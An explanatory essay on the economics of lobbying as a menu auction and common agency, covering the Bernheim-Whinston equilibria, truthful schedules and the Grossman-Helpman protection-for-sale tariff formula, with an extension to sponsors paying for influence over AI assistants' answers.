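# Lobbying as a menu auction, and paid influence over widely used AI assistants

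## What does it mean to bid for someone else's decision?

Lobbying is the attempt by companies, trade associations, campaign groups and others to influence what a government decides. One of the best-known economic models of lobbying treats it as a menu auction. Interest groups offer a policymaker different payments for different decisions, and the policymaker considers both the money and the merits when choosing. It is called a menu auction because each bidder submits a list of prices, one for each possible decision. The theory dates from 1986. Its most famous application is to tariffs (taxes on imports). *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992; published version 1994) explained them as the result of industry lobbies bidding for the favour of politicians who value both contributions and the welfare of voters.

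Companies, like governments, can make decisions that affect many people. A company that runs a popular AI assistant (a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT) decides how the assistant answers questions about products, medicines, politicians and other subjects. Manufacturers, governments and campaigners all have reasons to care about those answers, and some of them have money to offer. To judge whether the economics of lobbying can predict who gets their way, we first need to be clear about who is trying to influence whom, and with what.

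### Principals, agents and common agency

A *principal* is a party that offers something to get the decision it wants. The *agent* is the party that makes the decision. Sometimes several principals try to influence one agent. Economists call this *common agency*.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, point out that regular diners at a restaurant may try to build a reputation for tying the tip to the service. Each such diner is a principal, the waiter is the agent, and the decision is how the waiter divides limited attention among the tables. No diner employs the waiter, but each can make one way of dividing that attention worth more to the waiter than another. Since an extra minute at one table is a minute lost elsewhere, each diner's offer also affects the rest of the room, including people who tip the same regardless of the service.

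The same thing happens on a larger scale in commerce. Many manufacturers sell through independent brokers who carry several firms' goods, and a broker who works harder to sell one firm's goods takes some effort away from another's. In the 1972 census, brokers and other merchandise agents handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion in American wholesale trade.

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) calls the broker's case *delegated* because the manufacturers chose to hand over the decision, and a manufacturer who dislikes the result can try to sell some other way. The waiter's case is *intrinsic*, meaning that the agent already has the right to decide and everyone else has to accept the outcome. A politician who lets bribes or campaign contributions change how he legislates is also an intrinsic agent. Unlike a tax authority dealing with a firm, the contributors cannot impose terms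 on him, so they have to bargain.

Lobbying fits the definition easily. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) observe in *Common Agency and Coordination* that legislators face pressure from voters, contributors and party officials all at once. If a government is considering a tariff on steel, for example, steelmakers want it high and carmakers who buy steel want it low. Both can make offers to the government, so both are principals and the government is the agent. Car buyers would face higher prices, but however much they stand to lose, they are not bidders unless somebody organises them to make an offer.

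(This is not quite how people ordinarily talk. In everyday usage a lobbyist is the agent of whoever pays the retainer. In a common-agency model the client is the principal, the official is the agent, and the lobbyist is at most a messenger between them.)

### Payment for a decision, and things that resemble it

Lobbying need not involve any payment to the decision-maker. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), a standard that member governments adopted, defines lobbying and influence activities as actions that aim to promote an actor's interests in public decisions and elections, whether they target officials, the media or a wider audience. This definition does not require payment, but the menu auction is a narrower theory that covers only paid influence.

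A bid is a payment conditional on the decision. The principal pays one amount if the agent makes one decision and a different amount, perhaps nothing, if the agent makes another. Nobody has to write the condition down. A diner tips after the meal and has no contract with the waiter, but the waiter expects the tip to depend on the service, and that expectation influences the service.

American bribery law draws a similar line. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned a mayor of Portage, Indiana, whose city bought five trash trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The year after the city awarded the contracts, the dealer gave the mayor a cheque for $13,000. Prosecutors suspected the money was a reward for the contracts; the mayor said it was a consulting fee. The Court held that the federal statute makes it a crime for state and local officials to take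 bribes but not to accept gratuities for past acts, and that the timing of the agreement matters rather than the timing of the payment. The economic test is looser, because a reward that nobody promised can still work as a bid if officials have learned to expect such rewards. The test is also separate from legality, since many lawful contracts make payment depend on what the other side decides.

A *gift* arrives whatever the agent decides. A list of payments for each possible decision would show the same amount on every line, so the gift cannot make one decision more attractive than another. It may still have large effects in another way. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that most direct lobbying is of this kind. Lobbyists supply policy information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already agree with them, which makes it "akin more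 to a gift than a trade". This help doesn't change what the legislator wants, but it lets her get more of it done.

A *fee for access* buys a hearing. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get one. A liberal political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between policymakers and local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members who would attend were campaign donors, but the organisation told only a randomly chosen group of offices this. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when they knew. Because the group was chosen at random, shared ideology cannot explain the gap. The donations bought time with policymakers, who could still choose not to act on the chemical.

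The law also distinguishes gaining access from buying a decision. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court said that limits on campaign money must target quid pro quo corruption or its appearance, and described quid pro quo as "a direct exchange of an official act for money". It repeated the point in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Comm'n*, adding that the line between such an exchange and general influence "may seem vague at times". An economist would also find the line vague, because a donor who regularly gets meetings, and whose donations regularly follow helpful votes, may be buying both access and votes.

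A lobbyist can also influence a legislator with *information*. Showing her that a bill will close a factory in her district changes what she believes the decision will lead to, but not what she receives for making it. Hall and Deardorff note that in a trade of money for votes, either side may renege and there is no neutral third party to enforce the deal, while a lobbyist who provides information has a reason to mislead.

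### First-price and second-price auctions

An auction needs a rule for what the winner pays. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ann and $70 to Ben. Under the second-price rule, Ann can do no better than bid $100, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. If she bid less, she might miss the chance to buy the painting for under $100, and if she bid more, she might have to pay over $100 for it. Under the first-price rule, she would gain nothing by winning with a bid of $100, so she bids less. How much less depends on what she expects Ben to bid. If she knows his limit is $70, she bids slightly more than that.

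Menu auctions, at least in the lobbying literature, follow the first-price rule, under which each principal pays what it offered for the decision the agent takes. Bernheim and Whinston compare this with the Groves-Clarke mechanism, a relative of the second-price auction for choices that affect a whole group, such as which public project to build. Under that mechanism, each participant pays for the difference its presence makes to the others, and reporting its true values is its best strategy no matter what anyone else does. A bidder in a first-price menu auction has no such strategy, because a higher offer also means a higher payment if the agent takes that decision.

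### Who stands where when many people share an assistant

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which hotel to book in Lisbon. The company that runs the assistant, the *provider*, is the agent because it decides how to train the assistant, what standing instructions to give it and how to pay for it. Hotel chains, booking sites and the city's tourist board each want a particular answer, and any of them that offers the provider something in return for that answer is a principal. A principal that pays for the assistant to show or favour its hotel is a *sponsor*. The answer affects how good a room the person asking gets.

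Users have some power over the provider, because some pay subscriptions and all of them can leave. But one departure barely changes the provider's income, and users do not usually bargain together. They are in much the same position as the car buyers in the steel example, who have a stake in the decision but make no bid for it.

In the economic sense, the agent is the provider, though people in AI use the word for software that carries out tasks on its own. The language model inside the assistant writes the hotel recommendation, but the sponsor pays the company that sets the terms on which the model answers. The model is more like the customs officer who collects a tariff after the government has fixed the rate. Like customs officers, models can carry out instructions imperfectly, so what a sponsor gets may differ from what the provider sold.

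The waiter is a closer comparison here than the broker. A manufacturer who falls out with a broker takes the goods away, leaving the broker nothing to decide about them. But if a hotel declines to pay the provider, the assistant's answer still either includes the hotel or leaves it out. Its rivals' payments can hurt it either way, so it has a reason to bid even if it would prefer that nobody did.

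Only some of this counts as lobbying under the OECD's definition. A hotel chain that pays for a recommendation is advertising, but the definition does cover a foreign government that arranges for friendlier answers about a trade dispute, hoping to move public opinion before a parliament votes. The OECD's text lists artificial intelligence tools among the new channels of influence. The hotel chain's case and the government's have the same economic structure.

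### How to change a model's answers

A provider can sell influence over answers only if it can change them. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Each prediction depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set by training, and on the text in front of the model at that moment. *Training* changes the parameters. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of writing, then adjust it using examples and ratings of good answers. If those ratings reward praise for one hotel chain, the model will tend to praise that chain across many conversations, and there will be no instruction for an outsider to find. But training is slow, and its effects are hard to undo when a sponsor's contract ends. The *system prompt* is much quicker to change. It consists of standing instructions that the provider, or a business customer building its own service on the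 model, places before the user's text. An employee can rewrite it in minutes and give different countries different versions, and users normally do not see it. The assistant can also add passages from *retrieved web pages* to the model's text when it searches the internet. The provider chooses how to search and which results to rank first, so it can sell influence here too. But anyone who publishes a page that the search finds may also get words in front of the model, without paying the provider and without its knowledge.

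A provider may also sell the space next to an answer without changing the answer, as OpenAI does with advertising in ChatGPT. This is a very different product for the user than a sponsored answer, but to an economist both are decisions the provider makes and somebody else may pay for.

A shared assistant can be described in the vocabulary of common agency, but that does not make the theory true of assistants, or of politics. In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort build on the menu auction theory but object that its standard version makes politics frictionless, with a decision that always maximises the joint payoff of the policymaker and the contributing groups. They also object that it cannot explain why some groups become active while others stay out. It is also unclear whether the theory, even if it holds for governments, carries over to an agent that is a company with customers to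 keep, when some of those who want influence can get it by publishing a web page.

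## How does a menu auction work, and who gains from it?

The prediction that a menu auction maximises the joint gain of the bidders and the agent depends on an assumption about how people bid, as well as on the auction's rules. Bernheim and Whinston show that without this assumption, bidders can also get stuck in a worse outcome.

### The rules

An agent has to pick one decision, s, from a set. Bidder i gains gᵢ(s) dollars if the agent picks s, and offers to pay fᵢ(s) for it. The bidder's offers for all the possible decisions make up its *contribution schedule*. A bidder may offer nothing for a decision but cannot charge the agent for making it, so no offer is below zero. The agent may also have its own preferences, which the model represents as a cost d(s), in dollars, of making each decision. For example, if a high steel tariff would lose a politician votes, d is high for that tariff.

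All the bidders submit their schedules at the same time. The agent then picks the decision s that maximises Σfᵢ(s) − d(s), the total offered for that decision minus the agent's own cost. Under the first-price rule, bidder i nets gᵢ(s) − fᵢ(s). The bidders know one another's gains and the agent's costs, but the agent needs to know only the offers.

The schedules form an equilibrium if no bidder could do better by changing its schedule while the others keep theirs. Bernheim and Whinston prove that this is equivalent to four conditions. In these conditions, s° is the decision the agent makes, and F₋ᵢ(s) is the total that everyone except bidder i offers for s.

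- No offer is negative: fᵢ(s) ≥ 0.
- Given the offers, no decision pays the agent more, net of its cost, than s°.
- For each bidder, s° gives that bidder and the agent the largest joint gain, taking the other offers as fixed: gᵢ(s°) + F₋ᵢ(s°) − d(s°) ≥ gᵢ(s) + F₋ᵢ(s) − d(s) for every s. Otherwise the bidder could pay the agent to switch and keep some of the difference.
- For each bidder, there is a decision that the agent likes exactly as much as s° and for which that bidder offers nothing. Otherwise the bidder could trim its offers without changing the decision.

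It follows that the agent could lose any one bidder's money and do just as well, provided the other offers stayed the same.

### An example with two bidders

In an example from Bernheim and Whinston, an auctioneer is selling an object in two pieces, X1 and X2, and does not care who gets them. Bidder A values X1 at $6, X2 at $5 and the two together at $8. Bidder B values X1 at $5, X2 at $6 and the two together at $7. The total value is highest, at $12, when A gets X1 and B gets X2.

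The auction has many equilibria. Here are three of them:

| | Bids only for both pieces | Pieces the wrong way round | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's offers for X1, X2, both | 0, 0, 7 | 0, 3, 6 | 1, 0, 3 |
| B's offers for X1, X2, both | 0, 0, 7 | 3, 0, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Result | A gets both | A gets X2, B gets X1 | A gets X1, B gets X2 |
| A nets | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B nets | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Auctioneer gets | 7 | 6 | 3 |
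| Total | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Suppose B offers $7 for both pieces and nothing for either one alone. To get anything, A has to match that $7. A won't pay $7 for X1, which is worth only $6 to A, but can pay $7 for both pieces and net $1. The auctioneer is indifferent between the two bids, and in the model, such ties go to the outcome with the higher total value. B can't do better by offering a few dollars for X2, because A has made no offer for X1 alone to combine with it, and the auctioneer would prefer A's $7. Neither bidder can fix this alone, so $4 of value is lost.

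When the pieces go to the wrong bidders, the cause is similar. A makes no offer for X1 because B makes none for X2, and vice versa. The pieces also go to the wrong bidders in another equilibrium, where each bidder makes an offer for the piece it ought to get, but one too low to give the other a reason to bid seriously.

Bernheim and Whinston attribute these failures to shared expectations. If every contractor expects its rivals to treat a building project as indivisible, each will do the same, even if all of them know it could be split. Uncertainty about one another's values would not necessarily help, because contractors have no reason to bid seriously on an option when none of them expects the others to.

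### Truthful schedules

In a *truthful schedule*, a bidder's offers differ between decisions by exactly as much as the bidder's gains do, except that offers never fall below zero. The bidder chooses an amount nᵢ to keep and offers the agent everything above it, so fᵢ(s) = max[gᵢ(s) − nᵢ, 0]. The offers are truthful in that they reflect how much more one option is worth to the bidder than another, though they can be below full value. In the truthful equilibrium, A keeps $5 and so offers only $1 for a piece worth $6 to A.

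If everyone bids this way, the agent makes the decision with the largest joint gain. Each bidder offers gᵢ − nᵢ for the decision the agent makes, so the agent receives the joint gain of everyone involved, minus the fixed sum that the bidders keep. Suppose some other decision had a larger joint gain. The bidders would together offer at least their gains from it minus the same fixed sum, since the floor of zero can only raise an offer. The agent would then do better by switching, so its original decision could not have been its best choice.

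One reason to expect truthful bids is that a bidder loses nothing by making them. Whatever the others do, at least one of the bidder's best replies is a truthful schedule. The bidder can construct it from any best reply by keeping the offer for the decision that reply leads to and making the other offers truthful relative to that one. If the agent then switches, it can only be to a decision for which the bidder now offers more than before, and the bidder nets the same amount there because the schedule is truthful.

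The stronger reason concerns deals among bidders. Suppose A and B can talk before the auction but cannot sign a binding agreement. If they expect to bid only for both pieces, netting $1 and $0, they can agree to use the truthful schedules instead and net $5 and $4. Neither would then want to break the agreement. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group of bidders can improve on it with such a deal, counting only deals that would survive further deals within the group. Bernheim and Whinston prove that every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, and that every coalition-proof equilibrium gives the bidders the same net payoffs as some truthful one.

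The agent is not a party to these deals and may lose from them. The auctioneer gets $3 in the truthful equilibrium and between $5 and $7 in the five others that Bernheim and Whinston list. In one of those five, the pieces go to the right bidders, but A pays $5 for X1 instead of $1. The argument for truthful schedules is therefore more convincing where bidders can talk to one another than where the agent can keep them from talking.

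### Who keeps the gains?

Without A, the auctioneer would sell both pieces to B, who values them at $7. With A, the total value is $12, so A adds $12 − $7 = $5 and nets that amount. Without B, both pieces would go to A, who values them at $8, so B adds and nets $12 − $8 = $4. The auctioneer gets the remaining $3.

Each payment also equals the loss that the bidder's presence imposes on the other. A pays $1 because A's presence leaves B with X2, worth $6, instead of both pieces, worth $7. B pays $2 because B's presence reduces the value of what A gets from $8 to $6. The bidders' net payoffs are the same as under the Groves-Clarke mechanism.

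This exact rule holds for two bidders and an agent with no preferences of its own. In general, no group of bidders can net more in a truthful equilibrium than its presence adds to the total, and bidders net as much as those limits allow. Bernheim and Whinston illustrate this with three bidders and three decisions. The first decision is worth 10 to each bidder. The second is worth 16, 13 and 0 to the first, second and third bidders, and the last is worth 0, 0 and 13. The agent makes the first decision, for a total of 30. The first two bidders could have had 29 without the third, so the third adds only 1 and nets only 1, after paying 9. The other two add 17 as a pair and pay 3 between them. The third bidder therefore makes three-quarters of the payments, although the decision is worth the same to all three.

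Wanting something more does not necessarily help a bidder either. Suppose A valued both pieces together at $10 instead of $8. The best division would still be worth $12 and A would still net $5, but B would net only $2 and the auctioneer would get $5, because B would have to pay more to keep A from getting both pieces. More generally, the agent earns more when the bidders' interests conflict more. If two bidders are dividing a fixed sum of money, the agent gets all of it.

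So far, a dollar from any bidder has been worth the same to the agent. But some bidders can do the agent a large favour while giving up little themselves. Bernheim and Whinston allow for this by giving each bidder's payments a weight αᵢ. If the agent has no preferences of its own, it then makes the decision that maximises Σαᵢgᵢ(s). A bidder who can please the agent while giving up less therefore has more influence than a rival with the same stake.

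### Efficient for whom?

In this theory, a decision is efficient if no other decision would give the bidders and the agent a larger total gain. People who make no offers count only if the agent cares what happens to them, in which case their losses are part of d(s). If the agent does not care, a decision can harm them to any extent and still be efficient.

A commercial example from Bernheim and Whinston shows how far this can be from the public interest. Several competing manufacturers sell through one marketing agent. Each pays the agent a commission on every unit sold equal to its entire margin, the price minus the cost of making one more unit. The agent takes into account that selling more for one firm may reduce another's sales, and divides its efforts as a cartel would. Competition among agents passes the profits back to the manufacturers. The result is collusion in marketing, though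 not in the ordinary sense, since each firm chose its own agent and commission. This is efficient for the bidders, but it doesn't take their customers' interests into account.

Dixit and colleagues distinguish efficiency for the active players from efficiency for everybody. They show that if a government gives some weight to every citizen's welfare, lobbying leads to a policy that is efficient for all citizens, including those who do not lobby. With the lobbies' payments held fixed, no other available policy would make one person better off without making another worse off. This guarantee is weak, because a policy that takes a great deal from unorganised citizens and gives it to the lobbies can meet it, as long as reversing the policy would make the lobbies worse off.

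### When a dollar is not always worth the same

Bernheim and Whinston assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a bidder no matter how rich or poor the bidder is. Dixit and colleagues argue that this makes the model a poor guide to how policy distributes income. If a government in such a model could transfer money efficiently, it would push unorganised groups down to bare subsistence, and the model could not show how the organised groups would divide the proceeds.

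Their version lets each principal's satisfaction depend on the decision and the payment in almost any way, as long as paying more always makes the principal worse off. A truthful schedule now starts from a level of satisfaction rather than a sum of money. For each decision, the principal offers the payment that would leave it exactly that well off, or nothing if that amount is negative. The equilibrium is still efficient for the principals and the agent, but the decision may now depend on how the gains are divided, because a principal left with less money may be willing to give up less of it for the same result.

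Dixit and colleagues apply this to a government that can tax and subsidise goods or simply give people money. The government uses only cash transfers, because they waste nothing. If two or more lobbies are competing for transfers and one stops contributing, the government can cut that lobby's transfer by the missing amount and give the money to the others, whose truthful schedules return every extra dollar as contributions. The lobbies therefore have no bargaining power, and the government captures the whole gain. Each lobby does only as well as if it had stayed out while the others lobbied, which is worse than if nobody had lobbied. The lobbies are in a prisoners' dilemma, because if nobody were lobbying, each would want to start.

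A single lobby, by contrast, would keep the entire surplus if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the government would have no other contributor to turn to. If the two sides bargained instead, they would share the surplus.

Lobbies may therefore prefer a government that can only help them in wasteful ways. If the government must use production subsidies or tariffs, it can replace one lobby's contribution only by increasing its favours to others, and each increase does more economic damage than the last. A government that cares about that damage loses something by replacing a lobby, so the lobby keeps some of the gain. Dixit and colleagues suggest that organised interests might even unanimously support a constitutional rule that limits the government to inefficient ways of redistributing income.

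### What if the players have secrets?

*An optimal auction perspective on lobbying* points out that Bernheim and Whinston's model assumes the lobbies know each other's preferences but the government does not. The main objection to the theory is that this assumption is restrictive. Bernheim and Whinston accept this, but defend the assumption with the example of construction firms, which often know one another's costs well when the government does not. It is less obvious that groups on opposite sides of a political fight know what the other side would pay.

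Bidders may also not know how reluctant the agent is to do what they want. Martimort and Stole (2025) study this case in *Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information*, where the agent knows its own reluctance and the bidders know only the odds. A bidder that raises its offer to win over a reluctant agent also pays more to a willing agent who would have accepted less, so bidders offer less than they would with full information. If a bidder gains sᵢ from each additional unit of whatever the agent is doing, its truthful offer for one more unit is sᵢ with full information. When only the agent knows its reluctance, the offer is sᵢ − F(θ)/f(θ), or zero if that is negative. Here θ is the agent's reluctance, F(θ) is the probability that the agent is less reluctant than that, and f(θ) is the probability density at θ.

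This creates a free-rider problem that the original theory does not have. Each bidder holds back to save its own money and ignores the loss to others on the same side when the agent does less. As the same total stake is split among more bidders, their combined influence therefore shrinks towards zero. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes F(θ)/f(θ) equal to θ. When θ is 0.05, a single bidder with a stake of 1 per unit offers 0.95 per unit, while ten bidders with stakes of 0.1 offer 0.05 each, for a total of 0.5. If θ is above 0.1, the ten bidders offer nothing, but the single bidder still makes an offer.

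Private information can also make decisions more extreme. In another of Martimort and Stole's examples, two groups compete for shares of a budget, and only the legislator knows which group she favours and how strongly. If the groups knew her bias, she would give everything to one of them only if that bias were as strong as possible. When they don't know it, she does so for two-thirds of the possible biases, because each group concentrates its money on legislators who already lean its way.

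The outcome also depends on when the groups make their offers. An earlier version of the paper, Martimort and Stole's *Menu Auctions Under Asymmetric Information* (2024), considers the case where they make them before the legislator learns her own bias. The budget is then divided efficiently again, and she collects more. If the whole budget is worth 2 to each group, she can expect about 1.67 in total payments, compared with 1.48 when she learns her bias first.

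In Laussel and Le Breton's *"Favors" for Sale* (2005), the politician's secret is instead the total number of favours available to two pressure groups. The groups' net gains are larger if the value they place on extra favours falls quickly as they receive more. This fits the earlier result about conflict, since groups that are soon satisfied have less to fight over. The division of favours is efficient if the two groups have identical preferences.

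Private information also makes it harder to say which equilibrium to expect. Martimort and Stole again find many, including some in which bidders pay nothing for a range of intermediate decisions. They know of no version of the coalition-proofness test that would work in their setting. They focus on an equilibrium with smooth payment schedules, partly because the agent does better in it than in the equilibria with gaps that they construct.

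In both models, the bidders know one another's values, so neither model fully resolves the original objection. Martimort and Stole point to a related result by Mailath and Postlewaite about contributions to a public project, where each contributor privately knows what the project is worth to it. As the group grows, the chance that any one contributor will change the decision falls towards zero, and the outcome becomes inefficient even though nothing about the agent is secret.

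## How does the protection-for-sale model turn bids into tariffs?

The protection-for-sale model leaves out the private information that complicates later versions of the menu auction, and in return gives an exact formula for the tariff on each good. *Protection for sale made easy* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) says that most theories of trade politics since 1994 have used this framework because it has firmer foundations than earlier accounts of lobbying and is very easy to work with.

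### The economy and the government

The original model concerns a country too small to affect world prices. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman, 1995) restates that country's economy before extending the model to larger countries. Workers can make one basic good from labour alone, which fixes the wage. Every other industry also needs an input that is useless elsewhere, such as a skill that only steelmakers need. The supply of this input is fixed, so its owners earn more when the domestic price of their product rises. Nobody owns such inputs in more than one industry. Everyone has the same tastes, and an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

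The government can tax or subsidise imports and exports, and it divides the revenue or the cost equally among all citizens. It has no other way of moving money from one group to another.

In some industries, which the model takes as given, the owners of the special input have formed a lobby. Each lobby presents a contribution schedule. Everyone else takes part only as a voter, on the assumption that politicians will not spend time on small offers from individuals.

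The lobbies make their offers before the government sets its tariffs. In an older theory by Magee, Brock and Young, political parties commit to trade policies first, and lobbies then give money to the party they prefer. The money can help a party win, but it comes too late to change what the party has promised.

The government chooses tariffs to maximise

G = C + aW

where C is the total of the lobbies' payments, W is the welfare of all citizens before those payments, and a is the welfare weight. The people who pay are citizens too, so each payment also makes some citizens poorer, and Grossman and Helpman define a to allow for this. A politician who values a dollar of campaign money 20% more than a dollar in a citizen's pocket has an a of 5. One who values it 2% more has an a of 50.

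In *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, Grossman and Helpman offer a reason why a government would have this objective. Two parties compete for seats, and some voters are well informed while others respond to advertising. Good policies attract the informed voters and campaign money attracts the rest, so each party behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of this kind. In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000), they add that parties give welfare more weight when more voters are informed and when advertising works less well. That version counts only the informed voters' welfare, so it doesn't quite justify putting everyone's welfare into W.

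### From offers to a weighted sum

Suppose every lobby uses a truthful schedule, so that lobby i pays Cᵢ = Wᵢ − nᵢ wherever that is positive. As before, nᵢ is the fixed amount it keeps, while Wᵢ is its members' welfare before they pay, including what they earn from their industry, what they gain or lose as consumers, and their share of the tariff revenue. Putting these payments into the government's objective gives

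G = ΣWᵢ − Σnᵢ + aW

Each lobby keeps the same amount whatever the tariffs are, so the government chooses the tariffs that maximise ΣWᵢ + aW, the welfare of the organised groups plus a times the welfare of everyone. Members of organised groups appear in both parts, so a dollar counts for 1 + a if it goes to them and for a if it goes to anyone else, a ratio of 6 to 5 when a is 5.

Much of the model's appeal comes from this step. The government need not care more about steelmakers than about anyone else, but steelmakers' offers make it act as if it did. An economist can then solve an ordinary maximisation problem instead of analysing the auction.

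The same tariffs follow from a weaker assumption, which Grossman and Helpman call *local truthfulness*. It concerns only small changes around the tariffs the government chooses, and the lobbies' schedules need only be smooth there. When a tariff rises slightly, C′ᵢ is the change in lobby i's payment, W′ᵢ is the change in its members' welfare, and W′ is the change in total welfare.

1. The government has chosen its best tariff, so a small change cannot raise its total: ΣC′ⱼ + aW′ = 0, where the sum covers all the lobbies.
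2. Each lobby has left no profitable deal with the government undone, so a small change cannot raise their joint gain either: W′ᵢ − C′ᵢ + ΣC′ⱼ + aW′ = 0.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves C′ᵢ = W′ᵢ. If a slightly higher tariff is worth $1,000 more to a lobby's members, the lobby pays $1,000 more for it.
4. Putting this back into the first equation gives ΣW′ᵢ + aW′ = 0, which is the condition for maximising the weighted sum.

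Grossman and Helpman defend smooth schedules by arguing that they may hold up better against small miscalculations. But Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, see no clear reason for a lobby to make truthful offers for tariffs the government won't choose, unless the government sometimes chooses at random.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, get the same tariffs when they replace the auction with bargaining between the government and the lobbies, assuming that the two sides settle on the policy with the largest joint surplus. The amount each lobby pays depends more than the tariffs do on how the two sides reach a decision.

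### The tariff formula

We can find the tariff on steel by supposing the government raises it slightly and measuring each effect per dollar added to the domestic price. Domestic output is x, imports are m, the domestic price is p and the world price is p*. Each dollar added to the domestic price reduces imports by b tons.

- The steel owners gain x, because they sell every ton for a dollar more.
- Consumers lose x + m, because they pay a dollar more for every ton, domestic or imported.
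- The treasury gains m from the higher tariff, but loses (p − p*)b because fewer tons come in and each used to bring in p − p*.

The country as a whole loses (p − p*)b. This is the waste from a higher tariff, and it grows as the tariff rises. If we leave aside what the steel owners earn from steel, citizens together lose x + (p − p*)b as consumers and recipients of tariff revenue. Let α now stand for the share of the population that belongs to organised groups. These groups bear α of that loss. They also receive the steel owners' gain if steel has a lobby, so let I be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The best tariff for the government satisfies

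Ix − α[x + (p − p*)b] − a(p − p*)b = 0

or, after collecting terms,

(I − α)x = (a + α)(p − p*)b

On the left is what the organised groups gain from the transfer, and on the right is the waste, weighted by how much the government and the organised groups mind it. Dividing by imports and rearranging gives the formula:

t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] × (z/e)

Here t is the tariff rate. The left side, t/(1 + t), is the tariff's share of the domestic price, so a 25% tariff makes up 20% of the price. The ratio of domestic output to imports is z. The elasticity of import demand, e, is the percentage by which imports fall when the price rises by 1%.

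The first fraction describes the country's politics, and its numerator is positive for an industry with a lobby and negative for one without. Lobbies bid for higher prices on what their members sell, but their members are also consumers who want everything else to be cheap. As α rises, an organised industry therefore faces more opposition from other lobbies and gets a lower tariff. No one bids for an unorganised industry, and the government subsidises imports that compete with it. A larger a moves both kinds of industry closer to free trade.

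The second fraction describes the industry. When output is large, the owners gain a lot from each dollar a tariff adds to the price. If imports respond strongly to the price, a tariff wastes more and the government is less willing to grant it. For a given elasticity, fewer imports lead to a higher tariff, because the tariff drives away few tons and the country loses little. This may seem odd, since industries usually ask for help when imports are pouring in. Imai and colleagues suggest that this intuition may be about industries in which imports have risen, while the model describes a single moment.

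Suppose 30% of the population belongs to organised groups, an industry produces four times as much as the country imports, and the import elasticity is 2. Then α = 0.3 and z/e = 2. If a = 5 and the industry is organised, the formula gives (0.7/5.3) × 2 = 0.264. The tariff makes up 26.4% of the domestic price, so the tariff rate is 0.264/0.736, or about 36%. If the industry is unorganised, the formula gives (−0.3/5.3) × 2 = −0.113, which is an import subsidy of about 10%.

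| | a = 5 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Organised industry | tariff of about 36% | tariff of about 2.9% |
| Unorganised industry | import subsidy of about 10% | import subsidy of about 1.2% |

The higher value of a is close to Goldberg and Maggi's estimate for the United States. The table holds z and e fixed, but a tariff changes both, and it raises z by reducing imports. The formula is therefore a condition that the final tariff has to satisfy, and one can't calculate that tariff from free-trade output and imports.

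The same reasoning applies to exports. Under the model, an organised export industry gets a subsidy, and an unorganised one pays an export tax. This fits actual policy poorly, because governments restrict trade far more often than they promote it. Rodrik (1994), in *What Does the Political Economy Literature on Trade Policy (Not) Tell Us*, counts the failure to explain this bias against trade among the main weaknesses of the whole literature. Some governments also cannot legally follow the formula, since the U.S. Constitution, for example, prohibits export taxes.

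Grossman and Helpman find that if a country is large enough to affect world prices, its tariff has a second part, equal to one divided by the elasticity of foreign supply. Such a country lowers the price it pays foreigners by importing less, so even a government that ignored lobbies would want some tariff. The main version of their model excludes foreign lobbies because politicians often regard foreign gifts as tainted. If foreign lobbies can contribute, the home country's tariff is lower, especially when the foreign industry is large.

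### When does the government choose free trade?

If nobody is organised, *I* and *α* are both zero, so the tariff is zero too. The tariff also approaches zero as *a* becomes very large, because no lobby can afford to compensate the government for the harm.

When the organised groups are a tiny part of the population, α is close to zero. Their members account for little of the country's consumption, so they have almost no reason to bid for cheaper imports. Unorganised industries get roughly free trade, while organised industries get the highest tariffs that the formula allows for a given a, z and e.

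At the other extreme, every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one. I and α then both equal 1, so every tariff is zero. The lobbies' interests add up to the public interest, and their demands for transfers from one another cancel out. The lobbies still pay, even though voters who saw only the tariffs might conclude that lobbying had no effect.

### What do the lobbies pay?

The payments follow from the rule in the previous section that the government must do as well as it could if any one lobby offered nothing and the others kept their schedules. To calculate the payments, we need schedules that are truthful everywhere, because local truthfulness determines only the tariffs.

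Suppose first that steelmakers are the only lobby. They produce 100 million tons whatever the price, the world price is $1 a ton, and each $1 increase in the price would cut imports by 50 million tons. Free-trade imports are 45 million tons. The steel owners are too few to matter as consumers, and a is 5.

The steelmakers get a 40% tariff. Consumers lose $54 million, of which $40 million goes to the steel owners, $10 million goes to the treasury, and $4 million is wasted. The government counts this waste as a loss of 5 × $4 million = $20 million, so the lobby has to pay the government $20 million. The owners keep the other $20 million of their gain. The government ends up as well off as under free trade with no payment, and the lobby gets the entire surplus.

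Suppose there are two industries like this one, steel and cloth, each owned by a different half of the population. If only the steel owners lobby, they get an 18% tariff on steel and an 18% import subsidy on cloth. If both groups lobby, the result is free trade. The table shows each group's gain or loss after any payment, compared with free trade and no lobbying, in millions of dollars.

| | Steel owners | Cloth owners | Government receives |
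|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group lobbies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the steel owners lobby | +9.1 | −19.0 | 8.3 |
| Both groups lobby | −9.1 | −9.1 | 18.2 |

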